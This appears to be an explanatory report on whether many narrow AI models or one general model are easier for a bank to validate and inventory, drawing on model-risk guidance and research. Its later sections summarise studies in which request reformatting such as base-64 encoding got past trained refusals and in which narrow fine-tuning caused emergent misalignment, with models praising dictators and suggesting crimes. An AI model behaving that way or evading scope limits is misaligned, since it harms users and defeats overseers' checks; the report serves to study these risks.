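# Validating many narrow AI models or one general model: which is easier to oversee

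## The choice and the supervisory guidance that bears on it

An organisation that uses artificial intelligence (AI) for many jobs can give them all to one general model or run a separate narrow model for each. A model here is a system that turns inputs into an output that someone relies on, such as a credit score, a fraud alert or a letter to a customer. A general model, such as the large language model behind a chat assistant, takes on a new job when someone writes it new instructions. A narrow model does the one defined job its developers built or adapted it to do.

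The choice between many narrow models and one general model depends on oversight as well as price and performance. Somebody has to check a model before anyone depends on it, record its purpose, monitor it in use and withdraw it when it fails. A small model with a single job seems easier to check than a large model that can do almost anything, but many models seem harder to keep track of than one. Both can be true, so an organisation that uses many narrow models may spend less effort on each one but no less in total.

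Banks are a good place to look for evidence because they use models to approve loans, value assets and measure risk, and US supervisors have published guidance on validating those models since at least 2000. Validating a model means checking that it works for its purpose and finding its limits.

### Three things called narrow

The word "narrow" covers three arrangements, and they differ in what does the narrowing.

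In the oldest arrangement, developers train a model for a single job. They might take a lender's records of past loans, pick 20 numbers that describe each borrower, and fit a formula that uses them to estimate the probability of default. The formula may be inaccurate, and someone may apply it to the wrong borrowers, but no input can make it do a different task, such as writing a letter.

Fine-tuning produces a second kind of narrow model. Developers start with a base model, a general model already trained on a large and varied body of material, and train it further on a smaller set of examples of one job, such as several thousand customer complaints, each paired with a good summary. The resulting model summarises complaints without further instructions. It may still have the base model's other abilities, and a validator who hasn't tested for them cannot assume they are gone.

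The third arrangement leaves the model unchanged and restricts it from outside. Staff write instructions that limit it to, for example, questions about mortgages, and they set permissions that determine which data it can read and which actions it can trigger. Permissions are the stronger restraint because surrounding software can enforce them whatever the model produces, whereas instructions work only as far as the model follows them. The system has a narrow scope, meaning that the organisation has approved it only for certain inputs, tasks and actions, but the model inside it is still a general model.

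### A lender with 12 uses

The comparison uses a hypothetical lender, and all its figures are invented. The lender has 12 uses for AI. Each use is one job in one business process, with its own users and its own consequences if it goes wrong.

Seven of the uses produce a number. The lender wants to estimate an applicant's probability of default, price the loan, value the property that secures it, score applications for fraud, score payments for signs of money laundering, forecast losses across the loan book, and rank overdue accounts by the chance of recovering the money. The other five produce text: answering customers' questions, summarising complaints, drafting letters that explain a refusal, writing up notes of telephone calls, and answering staff questions about internal policy.

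The lender could license one general model and write 12 sets of instructions for it, each with its own permissions. Or it could run 12 narrow models, training seven on its own records and fine-tuning five from base models. Customers might notice little difference, but the people who have to vouch for the models would do very different work.

### Model risk and the people who look for it

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, wrote the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. The two agencies traced model risk to two main sources.

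A model can be wrong because of an error anywhere from its design to its code, and bad data or a convenient shortcut will do as much damage as faulty mathematics. People can also misuse a sound model. The lender's default formula may predict well for salaried borrowers and badly for the self-employed, and a manager who extends it to the self-employed creates a risk even though the formula itself contains no error. Banks do this deliberately when they apply an existing model to a new product, and without noticing when they keep using a model after customers and markets have changed.

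The lender's two plans carry different risks of misuse. Adapting a 20-input formula to a new task takes some work, often enough that a second person learns of it. A general model will return a fluent answer to almost any request, so one employee can start a thirteenth use by typing a question. However, having 12 models gives staff more opportunities to choose the wrong one.

The 2011 guidance also states that model risk increases with complexity, uncertainty about inputs and assumptions, breadth of use, and the size of the possible impact. A general model is complex and broadly used almost by definition. But the OCC and the Federal Reserve asked banks to consider the risk of their models in aggregate as well as individually, so the combined risk of the 12 narrow models matters too.

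The main defence in the guidance is "effective challenge", which is critical review by informed people who can identify a model's limits and get changes made. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they did not build the model and are not paid to approve it. They need enough technical skill to understand the model and enough knowledge of the business to see how staff will use it. They also need the authority or stature to make developers act on their objections.

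The people who use a model every day may not be suited to do this job instead. The OCC and the Federal Reserve thought their complaints were valuable but one-sided, because users look hardest at whatever affects their own results and seldom object to an error in their favour. A loan officer whose bonus depends on volume, for example, is unlikely to report that the formula for predicting defaults results in too many approvals.

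### The three parts of validation

Validation, as the 2011 guidance describes it, has three parts. They are easiest to see on the lender's default formula.

Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design. The validator reads the documentation and asks why the developers chose these 20 facts, whether the past loans resemble the loans the lender makes now, and what the formula assumes. This review includes sensitivity analysis, in which the validator changes an input slightly and checks that the output moves by a reasonable amount. If a one-dollar rise in income doubles the estimated probability of default, the formula is unstable. The validator also changes several inputs together, which can expose unintended interactions, and tries extreme values to find where the formula stops working.

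Outcomes analysis compares outputs with what then happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which compares forecasts with results from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose the formula gives 10,000 new borrowers an average default probability of 3% for the coming year. The lender should expect about 300 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently and all carried the same 3% risk, the standard deviation would be the square root of 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 17, and the count would fall between roughly 267 and 333 95% of the time. If 400 borrowers defaulted, the validator would need to find out why. The formula might be faulty, or there might have been a recession, which pushes many borrowers into default together and makes the true range wider than this calculation suggests. The test takes a year, so the guidance recommends early-warning measures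 in the meantime, and missed first payments would be an obvious one here.

Ongoing monitoring begins when the model goes into use. Staff check that the data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without permission. They compare the model's outputs with those of an alternative model, a practice called benchmarking. They also record overrides, which are cases where an employee sets aside the model's answer. If overrides are frequent, or consistently turn out better than the model's answers, the model often needs rebuilding. Through monitoring, the lender should also find out whether the model is being used beyond its original scope and, if so, check whether that use is valid.

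### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve sent out the 2011 guidance on 4 April of that year under a cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers know the whole package by the letter's number, SR 11-7. It applied to every banking organisation that the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to the organisation's size and how much it used models, and it called for a review of each model at least once a year. The third federal bank supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in June 2017. In 2021 the agencies added a statement on models that detect money laundering. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models annually. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) recounts this history and rescinds the 2011 guidance, the 2021 statement, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and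 the agency's own handbook on model risk.

The replacement is the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the three agencies issued together on 17 April 2026. It keeps the three parts of validation and the requirement for effective challenge, which still depends on expertise, independence and organisational standing. The agencies now explain how a bank judges materiality, or how much depends on a model, by looking at the model's purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. For models whose theory is hard to examine, they accept that measures of interpretability, or comparison with other models, may be more practical tests of soundness. The guidance no longer includes a fixed annual review, and the timing of validation now varies with the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes.

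Three other changes matter more for the lender's choice. The agencies expect the new text to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets, and relevant to smaller ones only if their models are unusually prevalent or complex, or their business goes beyond traditional community banking. They also say that non-compliance with the guidance will not bring supervisory criticism, though a footnote adds that they may still act against a bank that breaks the law or whose poor management of model risk leads to unsafe or unsound practices.

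The third change, in another footnote, excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions in pursuit of a task, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic. A bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

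If the lender has more than $30 billion in assets, its choice affects which uses SR 26-2 covers. With 12 narrow models, the guidance covers the seven that estimate something but not the five that write text. With one general model, it covers none of the 12 uses, including the default estimate. A default estimate from a formula is therefore covered while the same estimate from a language model is not, even though the consequences for the applicant are the same. Some cases are unclear because the footnote doesn't define "generative" or "agentic". A bank that fine-tunes a language model to return only a fraud score could probably argue either way.

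The agencies gave novelty, not low risk, as their reason for the exclusion, so it should not be read as a finding that general models need less checking. The break with 2011 is also less sharp than it looks, because the older definition of a model already required a quantitative output, which a letter or a summary is not. But because of the exclusion, a validator who wants to delay a general model's approval has to argue from the bank's own policies, while a colleague reviewing the default formula can cite a federal text on how to test it. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that bankers must sort out the concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves.

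### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November 2026, closed part of the gap by introducing a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate banks' use of "Super Intelligence". The OCC uses the term for AI in general, including simple fraud detectors, although in writing about the future of AI it usually means a system far more capable than any human. The agency is following an executive order that applied the new term to the technologies US law had called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential. It notes that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest.

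The framework has sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its organising idea is that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure or misuse grow. Examiners may see a bank classify a system by those consequences, by how much agency people have given it and by how closely they watch it, but not necessarily by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

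For the lender, this shifts attention from the model to its uses. An examiner who follows the framework will want more than evidence that a single general model passed its tests. The same model may draft call notes and estimate defaults, but these uses have different consequences and should receive different scrutiny, so having a single model is somewhat less simple than it appears.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the framework's components more fully. Before deployment, and again after any material change, a bank may write down what a system is for and what it is not for, who may use it, which data it may reach, what actions it could take and when a person should review or suspend it. That document defines the scope of a confined general model. Human control can be stronger, with a person approving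 each output before anyone uses it, or weaker, with a person monitoring the system and able in practice to step in. The framework also borrows from model risk management, but lets banks adapt the depth, frequency and independence of their checks to systems that can give different answers to the same input or that a vendor keeps updating.

The framework is advice to examiners. As Morrison Foerster point out, it sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks, though it shows them what an examiner may ask. Banks need not treat AI as a separate category of risk. The OCC also says they are not required to add up AI risk across the bank, whereas the April guidance describes assessing aggregate risk as sound practice for the models it covers.

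*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that federal supervisors were already asking about AI in routine examinations by June, without waiting for the framework. In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

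In April the federal agencies also said they planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. The request had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. That autumn the agencies were also consulting on how to manage the risks of outside suppliers, and on 13 November the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gave respondents more time. A lender that licenses its general model from a vendor has reason to follow that consultation too.

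## Deciding what counts as one model and listing it

The lender needs a list of its models before it can validate them. Banks call this list a model inventory, and it records each model's purpose, owner, limits and validation status. The lender first has to decide what counts as one entry. "One model" could mean a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. It could also mean one use, or a whole system that includes the weights, instructions, permissions, data connections and the people who check the output.

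Rule-makers also fail to distinguish between AI use cases, systems and models. In draft guidelines, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, expected a complete inventory of AI "use cases/systems/models", according to a summary by the compliance firm Waystone (2026). ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms and banks in Asia, urged MAS not to use the three terms interchangeably. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Their requirements for oversight and risk management systems take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

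### The lender's inventory, counted three ways

The number of rows depends heavily on what each row counts. The table is based on two assumptions: the five text models share one base model, and the four loan-application uses (default, price, property value and application fraud) run inside one system, while each of the other eight uses has its own.

| Unit of the inventory | One general model | 12 narrow models |
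|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 1 row | 12 rows, plus 1 for the base model |
| Use | 12 rows | 12 rows |
| System | 9 rows | 9 rows |

If the lender counts models by their weights, the general model gets one row and therefore one tier, the risk class that sets how closely and how often validators review it. If the lender chooses a tier that suits the default estimate, validators will examine call notes as if the notes decided loans, but with a lower tier they will give the default estimate too little attention.

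Counting uses solves that problem and makes the lists for the two plans the same length. However, the base model then disappears from the list, because nobody at the lender uses it directly. If its developer announces a fault, staff have to remember which five models came from it. The general model has a similar problem, because its 12 rows look like 12 separate models unless the same set of weights is recorded in each row.

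Permissions belong to systems, so a list of systems best shows what the AI can read and trigger. But in the narrow plan, the row for loan applications covers four models, so a validator who finds a fault in the property valuation model cannot record it separately.

The lender would do better with two linked lists, one of uses and one of models, in which each use points to the model that performs it. One bank in Singapore has built something close to this. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), MAS's review of banks' practices, describes a use-case inventory that combines the bank's AI model inventory with its records of data, technology and controls. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, similarly recommends recording each use, its purpose and the people it affects, so that one record can be used to comply with several countries'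 rules.

With linked lists, the general model needs 13 rows, 12 for uses and one for the model. The narrow models need 25 rows, 12 for uses, 12 for the models and one for the base. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey 2025* (2025), which covered 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, found that banks with balance sheets of €30 billion to €100 billion kept an average of 48 fields for each model. At 48 fields a row, the lender would maintain 624 entries for the general model and 1,200 for the narrow ones. The actual gap would be smaller, because a narrow model and its only use have much the same purpose, owner and limits, so their rows would repeat much of the same information.

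The narrow plan has more to record, but after most changes, fewer of its entries need updating. When the vendor replaces the general model with a new version, all 12 uses need another review at once, whereas retraining the default formula affects only one.

### What a useful row records

Eight fields do most of the work. The entries below are for the lender's complaints summariser, one of the five fine-tuned models.

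| Field | Entry | What it lets someone check later |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise written complaints for the complaints team | Whether the test cases match the job |
| Prohibited uses | Deciding compensation; answering customers | Whether the model can still do these things, and whether anyone is asking it to |
| Owner | Head of complaints | Who must fix a fault or withdraw the model |
| Base model and version | Base model B, version 3 | Which other models could share a fault in B |
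| Data sources | 4,000 complaints from 2023 to 2025, with approved summaries | Whether the training examples resemble today's complaints |
| Upstream and downstream models | None upstream; the letter-drafting model reads its summaries | Which models to test together |
| Tier | Middle of three | How deep the review should go, and when the next one is due |
| Last validation | May 2026, on version 2 of the summariser | Whether the version now in use is the one that passed |

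The last field needs a version number as well as a date. Without the version number, a model that passed validation in May and changed in June still looks validated in July.

Most of these fields appear in supervisors' lists. In *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, asks firms to record a model's intended use and compare it with its actual use. It also asks for operating boundaries, which are the range of data that developers used to fit a statistical model. For the default formula, one boundary might be incomes between $20,000 and $300,000, so an applicant who earns $900,000 would fall outside it. A fine-tuned language model has no such simple range, so its row needs a written description of prohibited uses and known failures.

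An inventory can be complete and still be inaccurate. At a meeting with banks in October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority reported that some firms' inventories contradicted their own policies. For example, a policy might set medium as the minimum complexity for any AI model, while the inventory rated the firm's AI models as low. The regulator's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) attributed several problems to wrong or missing entries, including an incomplete view of aggregate risk. A tier error matters more for a general model with a single row, because the wrong tier applies to all 12 uses.

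### What the UK and Canada count as a model

A bank lists a tool in its model inventory only if the tool meets the bank's definition of a model, which often comes from a supervisor. SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI and counts only complex methods that produce quantitative estimates as models. Britain and Canada use wider definitions.

The Prudential Regulation Authority defines a model as any quantitative method that uses theories, techniques or assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn input data into output, which may be qualitative. A language model applies statistical techniques to text, so on a plain reading all 12 of the lender's uses would involve a model under either plan. The definition excludes deterministic rules, such as refusing any applicant whose repayments would exceed 40% of income. But firms should still consider applying the relevant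 controls to a set of rules that is complex and materially affects business decisions.

Practitioners find the boundary less clear. At a discussion held by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025), heads of model risk from 10 banks and building societies thought that simple aids such as grammar correction might fall outside current definitions and that some AI systems were only partly within their remit. They were still debating how to treat qualitative outputs and systems that act on their own.

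Canada's definition is wider still. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, defines a model as an application of theoretical, empirical or judgemental assumptions, or of statistical techniques including AI, that processes input data to generate results. A model has one component that takes in data, one that identifies relationships between the inputs, and one that presents the result in a useful form. If the lender's senior loan officers had drawn up a points table from experience, without fitting it to any data, SR 26-2 would probably exclude it as a rule-based process, but the Canadian definition could include it because the table's assumptions are judgemental.

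Such a wide definition could fill an inventory with trivial models, so OSFI splits the listing into two steps. An institution first identifies every model it uses and records six facts about each: an identifier, a name and description, a risk rating, the owner, the developer and the origin. It then adds only the models whose inherent risk is more than negligible to the inventory, and records 11 more facts about each, including the version, the data sources, the approved uses, the limitations and the models it depends on.

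Firms asked OSFI whether they could exempt low-risk uses of a general model, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. In his covering letter to *Guideline E-23*, Amar Munipalle, an executive director at OSFI, answered that institutions could decide this themselves, based on how they apply the model. In effect, they would be rating each use. A lender with one general model could rate its use for call notes as negligible risk and its use for estimating defaults as high risk, but only if its list has a separate row for each use.

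The May 2023 text of the British principles is still the current version, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's official page for *SS1/23* (2023). It took effect on 17 May 2024 and applies only to UK firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. In practice, it may be starting to cover more of these firms' models. Grant Thornton's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* advises such banks that models of expected credit losses now need governance of the same standard if they feed into stress tests, which could include the lender's loss forecast. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that most firms at discussions held in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules.

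OSFI released its guideline on 11 September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The law firm DWW notes that the previous version covered only models that generate quantitative estimates. If a Canadian lender had the 12 narrow models, its five text models would therefore come under the guideline for the first time in May 2027.

### How long the lists are, and how complete

Model inventories vary widely in length. Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), a study of 44 banks, found some teams responsible for 25 to 74 models and one very large US bank with between 2,500 and 4,999. Deloitte's averages, which exclude the most extreme cases, were 58 models for small banks, 132 for medium ones and 365 for large ones. Six large banks had more than 1,000 models, and the longest list contained 3,774.

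Deloitte advises caution in comparing these numbers, because one bank may count a whole credit rating system as a model while another counts each formula inside it. Some of the variation between banks therefore comes from what they count as a model, which also makes trends hard to interpret. Moody's *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking* describes an early 2026 survey of 79 model risk leaders in which all the banks reported having more models than two years earlier. But Deloitte found slightly shorter inventories at small and medium-sized banks than in 2023.

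The 12 extra rows that the narrow plan needs are few compared with these totals. Banks already keep inventories of several hundred models, so the length of the list alone is a weak argument for a single general model. Making the inventory complete is harder. Three-quarters of the banks in Deloitte's survey said that their inventory held at least 75% of their models, and 86% said that it held at least half. The banks estimated these shares themselves, without being able to count the models they had not found.

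Many banks have also begun to list AI separately. ProSight (2026), an association of financial institutions, found in its annual survey that 59% of institutions recorded AI systems separately, up from 14% a year earlier. ProSight's summary doesn't give the number of respondents, so some of the increase may come from a change in who answered. RMA (2024), which later merged with another association to form ProSight, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders for an earlier edition. Among banks that used AI, the share that put it in the model inventory fell from 90% in 2022 to 66% in 2024. Both editions came before SR 26-2, so banks were moving AI out of the main inventory before the agencies' exclusion.

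Whether anyone validates a system seems to depend on where it is listed. In ProSight's survey, 87% of institutions at least sometimes validated AI they classed as models. For systems on a separate AI list, 42% never did so and 38% did so only sometimes. For AI they classed as a tool rather than a model, 60% did no validation. Some of this difference may be sensible, since banks may put their least important systems on the separate list, but the published figures don't sort systems by risk.

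The lender's general model would be an obvious candidate for a separate list, and its estimate of loan default would go there too. If the lender used narrow models instead, the formula for estimating default would stay in the main inventory, where validation is routine.

### How inventories fail

Unlisted copies are a bigger problem when a lender uses many narrow models. A fine-tuned model's weights are stored in a file, and a team that can read the file can copy it. Suppose analysts in the mortgage department copy the complaints summariser, train it on 500 mortgage complaints and keep the old name. The lender now has two models but only one row in its list, and the validation report describes only the original. Official retraining also adds versions to keep track of. If the lender retrains its five text models every quarter, it creates 20 new versions a year.

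No one seems to have published a count of unregistered copies, so any estimate of how common they are is a guess. Periodic searches will miss some. In ProSight's survey, 62% of institutions canvassed the whole organisation for new models once a year, so a copy made a week after one canvass could run for most of a year before the next. Recording a digital fingerprint of each approved file would help, because software can calculate a model's fingerprint before running it and refuse to run any whose fingerprint is not on the approved list. Further training changes the fingerprint, so this check would also catch the mortgage team's variant.

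A lender that licenses a general model on the vendor's servers has no model file to copy. MAS found that banks' inventories may record the provider, the version and the endpoint (the address through which their software reaches the model). But the lender's teams can still copy and edit its 12 sets of instructions. Each edited copy creates a variant that behaves differently under the same model version, so the instructions need version numbers as well.

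Vendor models inside other products can complicate either plan. The lender might buy call-centre software whose maker later adds automatic notes written by another company's language model. Firms asked OSFI whether such a model belonged in their own framework. Munipalle's letter made no special provision for it, but said that a review of a vendor's model should include any models that feed it. The lender depends on the vendor to disclose them, and only 2% of respondents to ProSight's survey said vendors did very well or extremely well at describing the opaque parts of their models. A lender that buys its 12 narrow models as 12 products has more suppliers to question, but a lender that thinks it has standardised on one general model may have several others inside its software, each with its own version and faults.

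An inventory row that conceals many uses is mainly a problem for general models. An employee can start a thirteenth use by typing a question, which creates no new file, purchase or endpoint and leaves the model's row correct except for its list of uses. A narrow model can also gain an unlisted use, as when a manager applies the default formula to the self-employed, but people can extend the formula only to other borrowers or other decisions about default. The lender could issue a separate access key for each listed use, so that software without an approved use could not reach the general model. This would not restrict uses in a chat window open to all staff, because one key would cover whatever people typed.

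Relabelling is the one failure that people have a reason to cause. Every model listed requires documentation and reviews, and participants in Oliver Wyman's discussion acknowledged that this gives firms an incentive to classify or declassify tools to manage the burden. SR 26-2 has made declassifying easier in the United States. The consultancy KPMG tells banks that its narrower definition of a model allows "aggressive inventory de-scoping". CRA thinks the definition may exclude k-means clustering, a common way to sort customers into groups, and warns that a tool's risk remains after the tool leaves the list.

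Under either plan, a lender can keep a tool off the list by deciding that it is not a model. With narrow models, the lender makes 12 separate decisions, and the owner of each tool may argue that it is too simple to include, but a wrong decision takes only one use off the list. With a general model, a single decision can take off all 12, and the lender could cite the agencies' own exclusion in SR 26-2. OSFI's two-step listing offers some protection in both cases, because a tool that staff judge harmless still has an owner and a risk rating on record, and OSFI expects institutions to approve and track any exemption.

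## Checking before approval that a narrow model is narrow

The lender's validators will test its complaints summariser on complaints. They can learn most of what they need to know from good results if the summariser can do little else, or if other software blocks everything else it can do. But if it can also answer customers or suggest compensation, those tests cover only a small part of what it might do in use. Validators therefore need to find out how narrow a model is before deciding what to test.

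*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) explains why narrow tools are easier to test. The paper is about policing, but its argument applies equally well to lending. The developers of a purpose-built tool decide in advance what counts as a correct output, and its inputs and outputs are limited, so they can calculate its error rate and compare that rate between groups of people. Open-ended text has no such agreed standard of correctness. Relins and Birks also warn that every tool built on a general model inherits that model's properties, even when tailored packaging makes the tool look purpose-built. All five of the lender's fine-tuned text models could have this problem.

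What to check before approval depends on how the model is kept narrow. A narrow model trained from scratch is limited by the abilities it lacks, and a fine-tuned one by its training to refuse other tasks. A general model confined to a narrow use is limited by the instructions, filters and permissions around it.

### Missing ability

The default formula is the easy case because it can only return a probability. However, it returns one for any 20 numbers, so the software around it has to reject applicants outside the formula's operating boundaries.

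Developers can build a similar limit into a model that reads text. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads a document and returns probabilities over a closed list of answers, which can include "none of these". It never generates text. An early version, trained on real legal documents, agreed with the language model already in production on 91% of the documents held back for testing. A fraud model built this way could not write to a customer, whatever anyone typed. But the design restricts the form of the answer more than the subject. The model reads its options from written descriptions, so staff can give it new questions without retraining it. Someone could ask the fraud model whether an applicant is likely to default, and it would return a probability that nobody had validated.

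Some skills may be hard to learn in isolation. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this by training small neural networks on an artificial puzzle, which was to work out whether a set of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Four simple tasks used four digits each, and a composite task used all 16. Of 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, none learned it within two billion examples. When the training also included the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 learned it. The researchers call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do well without training on a broad body of text. The lender's default formula doesn't need broad training either. A complaints summariser might, because it has to understand ordinary language before it can summarise anything, and this is a good reason to start from a base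 model.

If a skill needs broad training, developers could try to extract it from the general network afterwards. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, or deleting the parts of a network that matter least for the wanted skill. In their puzzle networks, the wanted and unwanted skills often shared parts. Even after the heaviest pruning the wanted skill could survive, a little retraining often brought back some of the unwanted skill too. Extra training that pushed the puzzle networks to use fewer parts solved this problem. The researchers then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in Python code. After some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant, which suggests that the model has no separate Python section to keep. They tested the pruned language models only on Python, so a vendor who offers the lender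 a pruned model would still need to show that it is narrower as well as smaller.

Developers can also leave a subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the main training set. The models performed about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. Refusal-style safeguards added after training were much weaker, and some quickly stopped working after further training on harmless encyclopedia text. A lender could unintentionally weaken such safeguards in someone else's model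 by fine-tuning it.

Even so, the filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave them the relevant passage, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use a supplied text. Similarly, a user could paste the compensation policy into the lender's summariser and ask for a decision, even if the model had learned nothing about compensation in training. Filtering also removes only the subject it targets, so it suits a short list of dangerous topics better than a rule such as "only complaints".

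### Trained refusal

Developers can narrow a fine-tuned model further by training it to refuse examples of unwanted requests. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with several others. In one experiment, the researchers allowed a 7-billion-parameter model six kinds of language task, including summarising and judging the tone of a review. Their examples of unwanted requests all came from mathematics and programming. They then tested the model on new mathematics and programming requests, and on kinds of unwanted request that had not appeared in training.

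| Method | Mathematics and programming requests refused | Other unwanted requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 70% | 42% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| Circuit breakers | 100% | 79% | 10% |
| Separate classifier | 100% | 91% | 19% |

Circuit-breaker training causes a model's internal activity to become scrambled when it receives an unwanted request, so its output becomes incoherent, often repeating words. The classifier is a small extra network that reads the main model's internal activity and accepts or rejects each request.

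A validator who tested the fine-tuned model only on mathematics and programming would conclude that it refuses 95% of unwanted requests. It refused 28% of other kinds, fewer than the same model with written instructions and no extra training. These averages hide large differences between kinds of request, so the gap matters more than the exact figures. The model appears to have learned to refuse mathematics and programming rather than everything outside its job. In other experiments by Yunis and colleagues, fine-tuning did much better on unfamiliar requests when the refusals in training came from more kinds of task, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever developers can collect varied examples.

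Changing the form of a request also weakened the limits. The researchers inserted false instructions, put a legitimate exchange before an unwanted one, and translated requests into base-64, which represents text as letters and digits. Base-64 got past every method, though the replies were mostly generic or unreadable. No method was close to perfect against the full set of attacks.

### Outside restrictions

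The first row of the table shows how weak written instructions can be. The model in that experiment is small and dates from 2023. A current one would probably follow instructions better, but the lender would have to measure this.

A classifier that screens requests is stronger. It caught 91% of the unfamiliar kinds of request, but it also rejected almost a fifth of legitimate requests, which the lender's customers would notice. This type of classifier also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a vendor may not provide, so a lender with a licensed model might have to use one that reads only the text.

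Permissions are stronger still, but they only limit what data a model can access and what actions it can take. A general model without access to the payments system can't send a customer a refund, but it can still promise one. Validators should therefore check both the configured permissions and what the model writes.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that its new training never touched. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for dictators and suggestions for crimes. They called this emergent misalignment.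 *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it occurred in 20% of answers to eight questions Betley's team had selected, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a security course.

Fine-tuning on incorrect advice can cause the same problem as fine-tuning on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and personal finance. Every set of incorrect advice made the model misaligned on unrelated questions, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended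 Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

Researchers disagree about the explanation. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they link to toxic characters in the original training text. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a persona the model had already learned, which then affects its answers on every subject. Nadaf found a similar structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero but also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't fully separate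 the two effects.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close 822 test questions were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. It was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for a single question would be less reliable. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Rewriting the training data in another format while keeping its content, such as turning bad medical advice into code, cut the effect by about half on average.

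A third account, from the conference paper *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, is that becoming generally misaligned during training is a more stable and efficient way for a model to fit the data than learning to be bad at one thing. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update, reports producing models that gave bad advice only on medicine, by penalising any change in behaviour elsewhere. A lender might want to use such a penalty on all its fine-tuned models, but in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), a penalty of this type prevented a model from learning some harmless tasks.

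### When the effect does not occur

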